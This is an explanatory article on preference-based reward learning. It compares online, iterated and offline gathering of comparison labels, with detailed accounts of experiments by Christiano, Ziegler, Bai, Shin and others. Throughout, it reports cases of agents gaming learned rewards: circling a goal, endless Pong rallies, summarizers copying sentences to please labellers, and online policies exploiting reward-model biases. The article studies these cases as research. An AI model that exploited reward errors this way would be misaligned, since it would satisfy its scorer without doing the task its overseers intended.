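# Online and offline preference gathering for reward learning

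## How rewards are learned from comparisons, and where the comparisons come from

Preference-based reward learning is a way to train an agent whose goal nobody can write as a formula. People look at two examples of behaviour and say which is better, a program fits a scoring function to many such answers, and the agent learns to behave in ways that score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to two papers from 2011. Researchers have since applied it to simulated robots, video games and language models, often under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In online gathering, people judge behaviour that the agent produces while it trains, whereas in offline gathering they judge a set of recordings fixed before that training began. The choice affects how many answers people must give and which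 mistakes the agent keeps.

### Agent, policy and reward

In a simulated driving task, a car must reach a goal on an open field, and the program that drives it is the agent. At each step the agent receives a state (the car's position, heading and speed, and the goal's location) and picks an action, here a steering angle and a throttle setting. The simulator then computes the next state. The agent picks actions according to a policy, which gives each possible action a probability in every state. A trajectory is the record of states and actions, in order, from one run, and a segment is any unbroken piece of a trajectory. A reward function gives a number to each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximize the sum of those numbers over a trajectory.

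Reward functions are difficult to write. A car that earns a point for every step spent within two metres of the goal can collect the maximum by circling the goal without ever reaching it. Kaufmann and colleagues list similar real cases, including agents that accumulated intermediate rewards without finishing the task and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Preference-based methods start from comparisons instead. A person who watches two clips of the car can usually tell which attempt is better, even with no idea how many points either deserves.

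### The Bradley-Terry model

Getting from judgements to a reward function takes an assumption about how the one depends on the other. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. Write R(A) for the sum of the rewards over segment A. The model then sets the probability that a labeller prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))),

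which is the logistic function of the difference in summed reward. Equal sums give 0.5, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A pulls ahead. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

The reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that produces the rewards in this formula. Its loss on one preference label is −ln P(chosen over rejected), and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss over all labels. Suppose the current reward model gives a total of 3 to segment A, where the car drives straight at the goal, and a total of 1 to segment B, where it drifts left. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is 0.13 and the weights barely change. If the labeller chooses B, the loss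 is 2.13, and training corrects the difference between the two totals about seven times as strongly.

Adding 10 to the reward of every step changes none of this when the two segments have the same length, because the extra points cancel. Comparisons identify only differences in reward (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. The label also applies to a segment as a whole and doesn't show which step earned the preference. The network has to infer that from many labels in which good and bad steps appear in different combinations.

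Real labellers are noisier than the formula allows, so researchers adjust it. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference by a temperature; at a temperature of 2, the example's prediction of 0.88 falls to 0.73. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a labeller answers at random one time in ten, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95. The cap prevents a single careless click on an obvious pair from producing an enormous loss.

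### The training loop

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, divide the procedure into four phases, which repeat.

1. Collect behaviour. The current policy drives the car, and the program stores segments of the result. In the first round the policy is random, so the car mostly wanders.
2. Ask. The program shows pairs of stored segments to a labeller, who says which is better or calls them equal. Each pair is one query.
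3. Fit the reward. The program trains the reward model on all the labels so far, with the loss above.
4. Improve the policy. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent on the reward model's scores, as if they were the true reward.

In the next round the car drives somewhat better, or at least differently, and the labeller sees kinds of segments that were not in the first round. Christiano and colleagues, who brought this loop to deep neural networks, ran the phases in parallel instead of in turn, so that the agent never waited for the human. Either way, the reward model changes during training, so a policy that scored well under one version may score badly under the next, and the learning algorithm has to cope with that.

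Most controlled experiments replace the human labeller with a synthetic oracle, a program that answers from a reward function known to the experimenter. This is cheap and lets the experimenter evaluate the trained agent against the true reward. The oracle in Christiano and colleagues' experiments always chose the segment with the higher true reward, while McKinney and colleagues sampled their oracle's answers from the Bradley-Terry model, so it picked the worse segment about 12% of the time when the true rewards differed by 2.

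### Two separate choices

The loop described so far gathers preferences online. Offline gathering runs the first phase only once, with a random policy, a human or an older agent driving the car, and takes every query from those recordings. The car may still drive for thousands of hours in the simulator while its policy improves, but nobody labels that driving.

Collecting comparisons in repeated batches falls between the offline and online approaches, and work on language models shows that the three lie on a continuum. In this work, the prompt serves as the state, the response serves as the action, and a query compares two responses to the same prompt. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained the same 9-billion-parameter model under several schemes. In their offline scheme, the starting model writes all the responses to be labelled. In their periodic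 scheme, after every 25,600 labels they fit a fresh reward model to all the labels so far and use it to train a fresh policy, which writes the next responses. Their online scheme adjusts both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave their human labellers new models roughly once a week, in what they called an iterated "online" mode.

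Papers draw the line between online and offline gathering in different places. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes its large batches from a "sequential" setting in which the policy changes after every pair. A footnote in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes batch methods as "only partially online". The settings differ in the age of the policy whose behaviour the labeller sees, which may be one label, 64 labels, a week, or the length of the project.

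A store of 1,000 segments contains 499,500 possible pairs, but a labeller will see only a few hundred, so the program has to choose which pairs to show. It can draw them at random. Bewley and colleagues did this after every run of their simulated aircraft, comparing the new trajectory with randomly chosen earlier ones. The program can also select pairs adaptively, using the current reward model to choose those whose labels would be most informative. Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward models to different samples of the labels and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, mostly asked about the pairs with the smallest gap in predicted reward.

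Queries can be selected adaptively without collecting new behaviour. *OPRIDE* (2026) presents an algorithm that chooses queries one after another from a fixed dataset, so it receives new labels during learning but no new trajectories. Common definitions of online and offline don't separate query selection from the source of behaviour. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls RLHF offline when only a pre-collected set of preferences is available, and online when further preferences "can be collected adaptively". *OPRIDE* calls its own setting offline, but it would count as online under that definition. Treating query selection and the source of behaviour as separate choices gives six combinations, and researchers have tried all of them.

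| Source of the trajectories | Pairs picked at random | Pairs picked adaptively |
|---|---|---|
| Online: the agent as it currently is | McKinney and colleagues; Bewley and colleagues; the online scheme of Asghari and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues; a further scheme of Asghari and colleagues, guided by the reward model's uncertainty |
| Iterated batches: the latest agent, in rounds | The periodic scheme of Asghari and colleagues | Singhal and colleagues, in most of their tasks |
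| Offline: a fixed set | The offline scheme of Asghari and colleagues | *OPRIDE* |

An experiment that compares the top right of this table with the bottom left changes two things at once. If the agent at the top right does better, we cannot tell from that result alone whether fresh behaviour or clever selection caused the improvement.

### Two meanings of "online"

The word "online" causes confusion when applied to language models. In the standard recipe, people compare pairs of responses from an early version of the model, and a reward model learns from their answers. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then has the language model write new responses and trains it on the reward model's scores. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes this last stage as "online" learning because the model being trained generates the responses during training. However, people don't label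 any of these new responses, and the reward model isn't updated.

The main alternative to that recipe is direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward of a response with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. Minimising the loss then trains the language model directly.

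In its original form, DPO uses a fixed set of pairs and samples nothing during training, so papers often contrast "offline" DPO with "online" PPO. However, both may use the same labels. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) derive the reward signal for the online methods from the same preference dataset they use to train the offline methods. Their experiment can therefore help show how best to use a given set of labels, but not whether new labels are worth gathering. Singhal and colleagues describe online methods that rely on a fixed set of labels as online with respect to the policy but not with respect to preferences.

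Online gathering in the stricter sense requires new labels on the new responses, though a machine can supply them. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), the current policy writes several candidate responses to each prompt and another language model labels the selected pairs, so the responses and labels are both new even though no human takes part. The term "on-policy" is also ambiguous. Strictly, it means behaviour from the policy being trained, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a looser use for preference data, in which the responses need only come from the current family of models.

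### What "sample efficiency" counts

A claim that one method is more sample-efficient than another can mean that it needs fewer labels, fewer environment steps or, loosely, less computation. A method that needs less of one often needs more of another.

Labeling takes people's time. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds over an average query, so 700 queries would take between 35 minutes and an hour. Label efficiency is how well the final agent performs, by the true standard, for a given number of labels. That number should exclude labels the reward model generates itself. In one task, Singhal and colleagues collected 2,600 labels from their oracle and had the reward model label another 16,000 pairs, so only the 2,600 should count.

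Environment steps measure how much the agent practises. McKinney and colleagues varied them from 1 million to 8 million for a simulated running robot while keeping the number of comparisons the same, which is possible because the agent can practise for any length of time between questions. Bewley and colleagues cut the training steps by several orders of magnitude by replacing their learning algorithm with one that plans ahead using a learned model of the aircraft's motion. Fewer steps mostly save machine time in a simulator, but on a real vehicle they would also save fuel and reduce damage.

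Gathering preferences more often tends to require more computing. Asghari and colleagues write that periodic retraining works better the shorter the period, but every round trains new models. At 25,600 labels a round, 200,000 labels take about eight complete trainings; at a quarter of that period, they would take more than thirty. The online scheme avoids this by adjusting the existing models a little at a time, but it generates 2,048 responses for every 64 labels it requests. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adds that a judge must be consulted throughout training, and describes a common compromise of generating a batch of responses from the current model before training starts or resumes and mixing it with older data. Tang and colleagues compare methods at an equal statistical distance from the starting model and don't account for computing, so a method that does better in their comparison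 may still need more computing to train.

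## The case for collecting preferences while the agent trains

Collecting preferences frequently takes computing time and requires people to keep answering questions for as long as the agent trains. Some researchers still favour it because a reward model is accurate only for behaviour similar to what it learned from, and training moves the agent away from that behaviour.

Suppose the car in the driving task has so far steered at random and has never come within 20 metres of the goal in any labelled segment. The reward model can learn from these labels that closer is better, but not what the car should do when it arrives. It has to extrapolate, and may give its highest scores to a car that crosses the goal at full speed. This mistake starts to matter only when the policy is good enough to reach the goal.

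Training also steers the agent towards mistakes of one particular kind. For any policy,

predicted total reward = true total reward + the reward model's total error on that policy's behaviour.

The learning algorithm increases the predicted reward, whether the increase comes from the true reward or from error in the reward model. The agent avoids behaviour that the model underrates and is drawn to behaviour that the model overrates, so a long run against a fixed reward model tends to end in behaviour that the model scores too highly. Labels should therefore be collected on the agent's current behaviour as it trains, so that they cover this overrated behaviour.

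In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of language models to summarize Reddit posts, training some lightly and others heavily against one of their earlier reward models. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and the gap grew until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

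### The experiment of Christiano and colleagues

Christiano and colleagues ran the founding experiment for online preference gathering with deep networks in 2017, on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. To make sure the agent could learn its goal only from comparisons, they blanked out the on-screen score in the Atari games. They also removed episodes that stop early, because if a run ends whenever the robot falls over, the agent can learn from the ending that falling is bad.

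Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three networks as their reward model, and the agent received the average of the three rescaled scores. Clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers looked for the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. To choose queries, they drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three networks disagreed most. According to the conference version of the paper, they drew these pairs from the agent's latest behaviour.

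They asked more questions early in training than late. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. After that the rate of labelling fell in proportion to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000),

where T is the number of frames the agent has practised, so the rate halves by 2 million frames and drops to a quarter by 6 million. The Atari runs began with 500 comparisons of random play, and the rate then declined more slowly, with 5 million in place of 2 million. This schedule is a compromise between having a decent reward model at the start and having labels left over for the states that the agent reaches later. On Atari the reward model also learned only from the most recent 3,000 labels, so that a large stock of old ones couldn't drown out the new.

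With 700 labels, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on all eight robot tasks. With 1,400 labels from the synthetic oracle, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually comes before success. Depending on the task, labels from people were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the oracle's. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where labels from people worked better than the oracle's because the instructions told people to prefer a robot standing upright.

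The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks, and human labellers answered 5,500 queries per game. (One sentence in the paper lists 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels for Atari, but those are the robot figures; the detailed results refer to 3,300 and 5,500.) On BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 oracle labels matched or came close to training on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, the agent got near that level more slowly, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout it never reached it. Human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels failed to clear the first level. On the racing game Enduro, it beat the agent trained on the true reward, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences between human and oracle labels are weak evidence.

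The researchers also taught robots behaviours for which no score existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries, which took less than an hour to answer, and a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 queries.

### What happened when all the queries came first

These results show that gathering preferences online works, but not that it is necessary. To test whether it is, Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time. They used the oracle in all of them, with 700 labels on the robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari.

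In the most important ablation, all the queries came from the beginning of training. The Atari version performed poorly even though it had 5,000 labels, less than 10% fewer than the standard setup. The authors attribute this to a change in the occupancy distribution (how often the agent visits each state). The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part could lead to very strange behavior. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A plausible reason is that a random paddle constantly misses the ball and rarely beats its opponent, so the early clips contain many lost points and few won ones. The authors conclude that human feedback should be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

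*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) supports collecting preferences while the agent trains. It reports persistent reward hacking, in which an agent exploits errors in its reward, only in runs where the experimenters had frozen the preference feedback.

Another ablation replaced the selected queries with random ones. Selecting queries by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, and the authors call their method "a crude approximation". This result helps separate two easily confused choices in online collection, whether to gather preferences on fresh behaviour and how to select the queries. The agents needed fresh behaviour, but query selection was much less clearly useful.

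Two of the remaining ablations changed the form of the labels. When people or an oracle compared single frames instead of clips, the reward model needed many more comparisons to reach the same result, although longer clips were less informative per frame. When the oracle gave a clip's total reward as a number instead of comparing two clips, the robots did much worse, probably because the size of rewards varies so much. On Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better. Another ablation removed the ensemble, which also meant choosing queries at random, and another removed one of the two safeguards against overfitting. The paper plots the results of these last two without discussing them.

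The main ablation is a clean comparison with a large effect, averaged over five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. However, its fixed set came from an agent that had learned almost nothing, which is about the least informative set anyone could label. The experiment shows that labels on random behaviour are a bad basis for training a skilled agent, but it doesn't test a fixed set that includes skilled behaviour.

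### The first comparison with language models

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) tested the same question on GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. The answer might have been different, because a language model starts out far more competent than a game agent that moves its paddle at random. People picked the best of four responses, and a penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

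In the offline version, people labelled only the starting model's responses. In the online version, they labelled the current model's responses throughout training, and the reward model was retrained from scratch 20 times per run on all the labels so far. Even so, three quarters of the labels scheduled for after the start had to be collected by halfway through training. Labellers from the same pool then compared the two finished models on 1,024 texts per task, with three people voting on each.

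| Task | Labels for each model | Online model preferred | Offline model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Continue a story descriptively | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summarize a Reddit post | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summarize a news article | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Gathering preferences online made a clear difference to summaries but not to style. The authors suggest that style needs very little data, since 5,000 labels did as well as 20,000. The starting model was weak at summarization. When the authors checked 30 of its summaries from each dataset, only six in each were accurate, so an offline labeller would rarely have had an accurate summary to prefer.

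The summarization result is less certain than the table suggests. The paper's introduction gives the Reddit preference as 71%, not 64%. More seriously, each figure compares single training runs, and runs varied a lot. The online Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels lost to the one trained on 30,000 by 60% to 40%, a margin nearly as large as the one between online and offline. On news articles, the online model scored about three points higher on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, but according to a footnote, this gap may be largely noise.

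The online models learned to copy 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% of those in their news summaries whole from the source. On Reddit, labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers thought the human summaries were better, and suspected that labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. Online gathering had therefore trained the models to match the labellers' preferences closely, including their shortcuts. Because the same pool of labellers made the final comparison, we can't conclude from the 64% that the online summaries were better by the researchers' own standard.

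### Labelling in real time, and the return to batches

The copying went unnoticed partly because the labels arrived during training. Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to maintain label quality over a long run. By the time they identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's answers, and they often discovered a drop in quality only after training had finished. On Reddit summaries, their labellers agreed with them 46% of the time. Two of the authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 25% agreement.

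Keeping people on call also causes problems. Christiano and colleagues had contractors sign up for time slots in a spreadsheet and warned them that the server might run out of clips. When one contractor departed from the labelling schedule, the learning curve for that robot became irregular. Christiano and colleagues suggest that uneven labelling was one reason people did worse than the oracle on Atari, since it could concentrate labels on whatever the agent was doing at the time. Ziegler and colleagues had their program pause training whenever labelling fell behind schedule. Their system also had to collect data, fit the reward model and train the policy at the same time, so a bug in any of the three stopped everything.

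Another difficulty is that the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward, and on the robot tasks they added a bonus for varied actions so that the policy would not converge before the reward did. This worked well enough, though training on learned rewards was still less stable than training on true ones.

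Collecting preferences in batches answers most of these objections. Ziegler and colleagues themselves proposed it as the right middle ground, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains between batches. Labelers don't have to answer within minutes, and engineers can inspect the reward model separately from the policy. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* uses large batches because updating a large language model takes substantial resources.

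Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, put the plan into practice in 2020. They describe it as a move "entirely to the offline setting", but their batches included summaries from newly trained policies, so in the terms used here it was iterated collection. They made the move mainly to improve the quality of the labels. With more time, they could train the labellers in detail, answer questions in a shared chat room and monitor agreement. On a subset of comparisons, labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another. In most batches, they also repeated a standard comparison between the human-written summaries and those of an early model, to detect gradual changes in the labellers' standards.

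Label collection was only loosely tied to the agent's training. According to counts in the paper's appendix, successive reward models were trained on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons, and fewer than a quarter of the final set involved a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues say they had no systematic plan and sampled from whichever policies seemed best at the time. Their models' summaries did beat the human-written ones, but they ran no version with a fixed set of comparisons, so it is unknown how much the later batches contributed.

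### Weekly rounds

Bai and colleagues ran such a comparison on an assistant with 52 billion parameters. They went back to the labellers because their reward models became less reliable at high scores. Few responses in the early data were good enough to score highly, yet training was pushing the policy towards those scores. If people labelled the trained policy's responses, the next reward model could be trained on comparisons between very good responses.

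Their data on helpfulness came in three parts. The first had 44,000 comparisons of responses from the initial model. The second had 52,000 comparisons, for which the initial model typically wrote 16 candidates and an early reward model picked the best. The third had 22,000 comparisons from the weekly rounds, which ran for about five weeks and used models trained by reinforcement learning. In each round, they used the enlarged dataset to train new reward models and policies. As the responses improved, they became harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time on the first part, 70% on the second and 67% on the third.

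Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from this process to earlier ones, but the newer models also had more data and better training settings. To remove those advantages, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only the first part of the data, and the other used an even mixture of all three parts. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy that used the mixture.

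This is better evidence than the summarization result, because the team held the size of the dataset fixed and varied only its contents. But only a third of the better dataset came from the weekly rounds. Another third came from the initial model with a filter applied, which requires no retraining of the policy, and we can't tell from the experiment which third produced the improvement. The team also mentions that their crowdworkers probably got better as the project went on, which would have made the later labels more accurate regardless of which model they described. And the original problem remained after the weekly rounds, since the reward models' predictions still failed to match the crowdworkers' ratings of the new policies.

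All three controlled comparisons, one on games and robots, one on summaries and one on assistants, tested labels collected during training against labels collected only on the starting policy's behaviour. This baseline is realistic because the starting policy is what a developer has at the start. But the comparisons don't show whether a fixed set of labels covering a wider range of behaviour would have worked as well as labels collected during training.

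Bai and colleagues also note that, even when preferences are collected in batches, reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses more alike, so each round of labelling may cover a narrower range than the last. They countered this by showing labellers several versions of the model at once, taken from different stages of training and different rounds.

### Whose judgement, and of which agent

In online gathering, people also judge an agent that is still bad at its task, which may change their answers. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but the long one is better for a driver who might slip. In a study with human participants, they found that changing what people believed about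 the agent's abilities changed their preferences. According to their theory, labellers should consider what the agent will be able to do after training. Someone who watches a clumsy early version may well judge by its current abilities instead, and those labels stay in the dataset after the agent has improved. The study did not test this directly. Clear instructions might help. Christiano and colleagues, for example, told their contractors to judge only the events they could see in the clip.

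The argument for collecting preferences while the agent trains assumes that the labeller's judgement stays sound as the agent's behaviour changes. A machine labeller is always available, but its judgement may not stay sound. *CroCo* (2026), on tuning language models across languages, compares online and offline forms of DPO that use the same ready-made reward model to supply preferences. The offline form rose to about 0.6 above its baseline within 200 steps and held there, while the online form stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout. The paper attributes this to the online policy training on live scores of its own output and so learning to exploit the reward model's biases. A person can at least recognize when a new response is strange. A fixed reward model, like any other, is less reliable away from its training data, so collecting more of its labels on unfamiliar responses may only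 repeat its errors.

### Preference rounds in practice

The remaining objection is cost. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, calls iterated collection effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming". The cost was low for small agents. Christiano and colleagues estimated about $25 of computing for an Atari run and about $36 for 5,000 labels at the American minimum wage. Both figures are higher for language models, and the defence is that each fresh label improves the model more. In *LIONs* (2024), for example, a round of 10,000 online samples brought a model about level on a chat benchmark with one trained on 100,000 offline samples, though it did little for scores on tests of knowledge.

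Repeated rounds of feedback and training have also been used outside chat. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an agent that builds towers in a simulated world when people ask it to in speech or writing. The team collected 55,000 episodes with an agent that had learned by imitation, trained a new one on people's feedback, and then repeated the cycle once as a proof of concept. They wrote that further research was needed on how best to interleave training and interaction.

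*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, states that in production the process "is rarely a single pass" and that developers keep updating both the preference data and the reward models, but it gives no figures. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) is a first-hand report on chat models in production, whose developers add a new batch of preferences at each iteration. Adding a batch reliably made the reward model better at predicting preferences in that batch but brought no significant improvement on earlier ones. The developers infer that each batch holds fairly distinct preferences.

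We would expect this pattern if labels go out of date as the model changes. It could also have other causes, since the batches include both static and interactive chats, and the topics or the labellers may have changed between batches. One company's report can't establish what the rest of the industry does, but it shows that a developer kept paying for new preferences well after the first reward model was working.

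## The case for collecting preferences on a fixed set of trajectories

The case for offline gathering starts with settings where new behaviour is dangerous or expensive and recordings already exist. Online gathering requires letting a half-trained agent act. This is safe in a driving simulator, where crashes hurt no one, but it would be unacceptable to let such an agent choose drugs for patients in intensive care. Hospitals already keep records of past treatments and what followed, and a doctor can compare two of these records without changing anyone's care.

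*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) applies the argument to robots. To show a person new behaviour, a developer must either run it on the robot, which is costly and may be unsafe, or build a simulator accurate enough for people to judge the behaviour. Training the agent raises the same problem. If the queries and the training both use recordings, the agent doesn't have to act on the robot or in a simulator until it has finished learning.

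Offline gathering also avoids the trouble Ziegler and colleagues had with labels that arrived during training, since a developer can check all the labels and test the reward model on pairs it hasn't seen before training any agent. The developer can later relabel the same recordings for a different goal.

Some of this convenience disappears when a program selects the queries adaptively, because it has to refit the reward model between questions while the labeller waits. In a small user study, Shin and colleagues found the wait too long, so they had each participant label 100 random pairs beforehand, and the program then chose its queries from those pairs.

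### From recordings to a policy

Shin and colleagues call their method offline preference-based reward learning (OPRL). It has four steps.

1. Cut the recordings into short segments, pair them at random, and have a person label a few pairs. The first batch had 5 pairs for the maze tasks and 50 for a running robot.
2. Train seven reward networks on these labels, each from different random starting weights. Together they approximate a probability distribution over reward functions. Where the labels settle a question the networks agree, and elsewhere they tend to differ.
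3. Search the recordings for the pair that divides the networks most, ask about it, retrain, and repeat. If a fraction p of the networks prefers segment A, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when they split four to three and zero when they are unanimous.
4. Score every step of every recording with the finished reward model, and train a policy on the scored recordings.

In step 3 they also tried expected information gain, which favours pairs where each network makes a confident prediction but the predictions conflict. They also tried replacing the seven networks with a single network that has random parts switched off on each pass.

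Step 4 uses offline reinforcement learning. An ordinary learning algorithm soon corrects its overestimate of an action by trying that action. An offline algorithm can't do this, so most keep the policy close to the recorded actions. The main experiments used advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected.

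### Benchmarks that hardly need a reward

Before testing OPRL, Shin and colleagues checked whether the reward mattered on the standard benchmarks. They took datasets from D4RL, a widely used offline reinforcement learning collection, and replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward. On medium-skill recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, AWR earned a return of 4,096 with the true reward and 3,984 with the constant one. On comparable recordings of Hopper, a one-legged robot, AWR did slightly better with the constant reward than with the true one.

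This happens because AWR with a zero reward gives every recorded action the same weight, so it becomes behavioural cloning, which simply imitates the recordings. An agent that imitates skilled recordings will be skilled whatever the reward. Ending runs early after a fall can also reveal the goal, because a constant positive reward adds up to more over longer runs. Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings from their tasks.

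This undermines many possible claims of label efficiency, because a method that comes close to the true reward's performance after ten labels on a benchmark like these might have done so with none. Shin and colleagues report scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and training on the true reward gets 100. Converted to that scale, the constant reward scores 97 on HalfCheetah's medium recordings. Their five ways of choosing queries, including random choice, scored between 94 and 103 there, so we can't tell from this benchmark whether the labels taught the agent anything.

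The main tests used five datasets on which a trivial reward did clearly worse than the true one. The table also gives the result for the better of the two trivial rewards, on the same scale.

| Dataset | Trivial reward | Labels on random pairs | Labels chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 78 | 94 |
| Medium maze | −11 | 72 | 86 |
| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 80 | 96 | 114 |
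| Highway merging | −73 | 110 | 89 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 75 | 80 | 105 |

The labels clearly mattered in the mazes, and few were needed there, about 10 in the small maze and 15 in the medium one, compared with about 200 for HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah and in the kitchen, a trivial reward already gets at least three quarters of the way to a score of 100, so scores near 100 are less impressive than they look. The paper's discussion says that choosing by disagreement beat choosing at random on all five tasks, but its results show random choice ahead on highway merging. Each figure is also an average of only three runs. When the researchers gave less weight to the extreme runs, disagreement's 15-point advantage in the medium maze shrank to less than one point.

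The highway merging results also show the limits of testing a reward model before use. After ten rounds, the model trained on disagreement queries predicted 88% of unseen comparisons correctly, compared with 84% for the model trained on random queries. Yet the less accurate model produced the better policy.

Whether learning from a dataset requires an informative reward also depends on the algorithm. On recordings of HalfCheetah learning, AWR did nearly as well with a constant reward as with the true one. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data, scored 5,603 with the true reward and at most 1,145 with a trivial one. Any claim of label efficiency on such data therefore needs a control run that uses the same algorithm and recordings with a constant reward.

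### Behaviour that no recording shows

Shin and colleagues also built tasks in which imitation couldn't succeed. One dataset showed a ball travelling between random points in an open maze. One author compared segments and preferred counter-clockwise movement. The trained agent then circled the maze indefinitely by combining pieces of different journeys, although no recording contained a complete circuit. With other labels, training on the same recordings produced agents that circled clockwise, traced a Z or stayed near the top.

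In another task, a cart carries a hinged pole. The dataset held 1,000 runs of 200 steps under random control, in which the pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 steps. The trained agent kept it upright and in view for 111 steps. Another agent, trained to swing the pole counter-clockwise, did so for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the dataset. An agent trained with a constant reward would only imitate the random control in the dataset, so a constant reward can't explain these gains.

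Six volunteers then taught agents to reach a goal in the medium maze. With 15 labels from each person, the agents averaged 120 when the program picked the pairs at random and 117 when it picked them by disagreement. Agents trained on the true reward scored 135, and those trained on a trivial reward scored at most 35. All six volunteers also successfully taught the circling behaviour. The study was small and the tasks were easy, but it shows that the method can work with human judgement, not only with a synthetic oracle.

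### Asking about simulated behaviour

OPRL can collect preferences only on recorded trajectories. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limit by training a model of the environment on the recordings. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action, so it can generate new trajectories for people to compare without interacting with the real environment. In medicine, doctors could also judge synthetic patients while the real records stay private.

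The Sim-OPRL algorithm trains five environment models and five reward models. For each reward model, it finds the policy that would be best if that reward were correct, subtracting a penalty wherever the environment models disagree. It runs these policies in the learned environment and asks for a preference between the pair of trajectories on which the reward models differ most. It therefore collects labels only for behaviour that might turn out to be the best. The final policy is the one that does best after penalties for uncertainty about both the environment and the reward.

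A five-state example shows why simulating trajectories can help. Every recorded trajectory passes through a bad state, so the penalty for that state appears on both sides of each comparison and largely cancels. A simulated trajectory can avoid the bad state, and a single comparison then reveals the penalty. Sim-OPRL needed 4 labels on this problem, while choosing recorded trajectories by disagreement needed 30.

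Pace and colleagues prove a guarantee for each approach. Leaving out logarithms, with high probability the final policy falls short of the best one by at most

E + C·k/√N with stored trajectories, and

E + k/√N with simulated ones.

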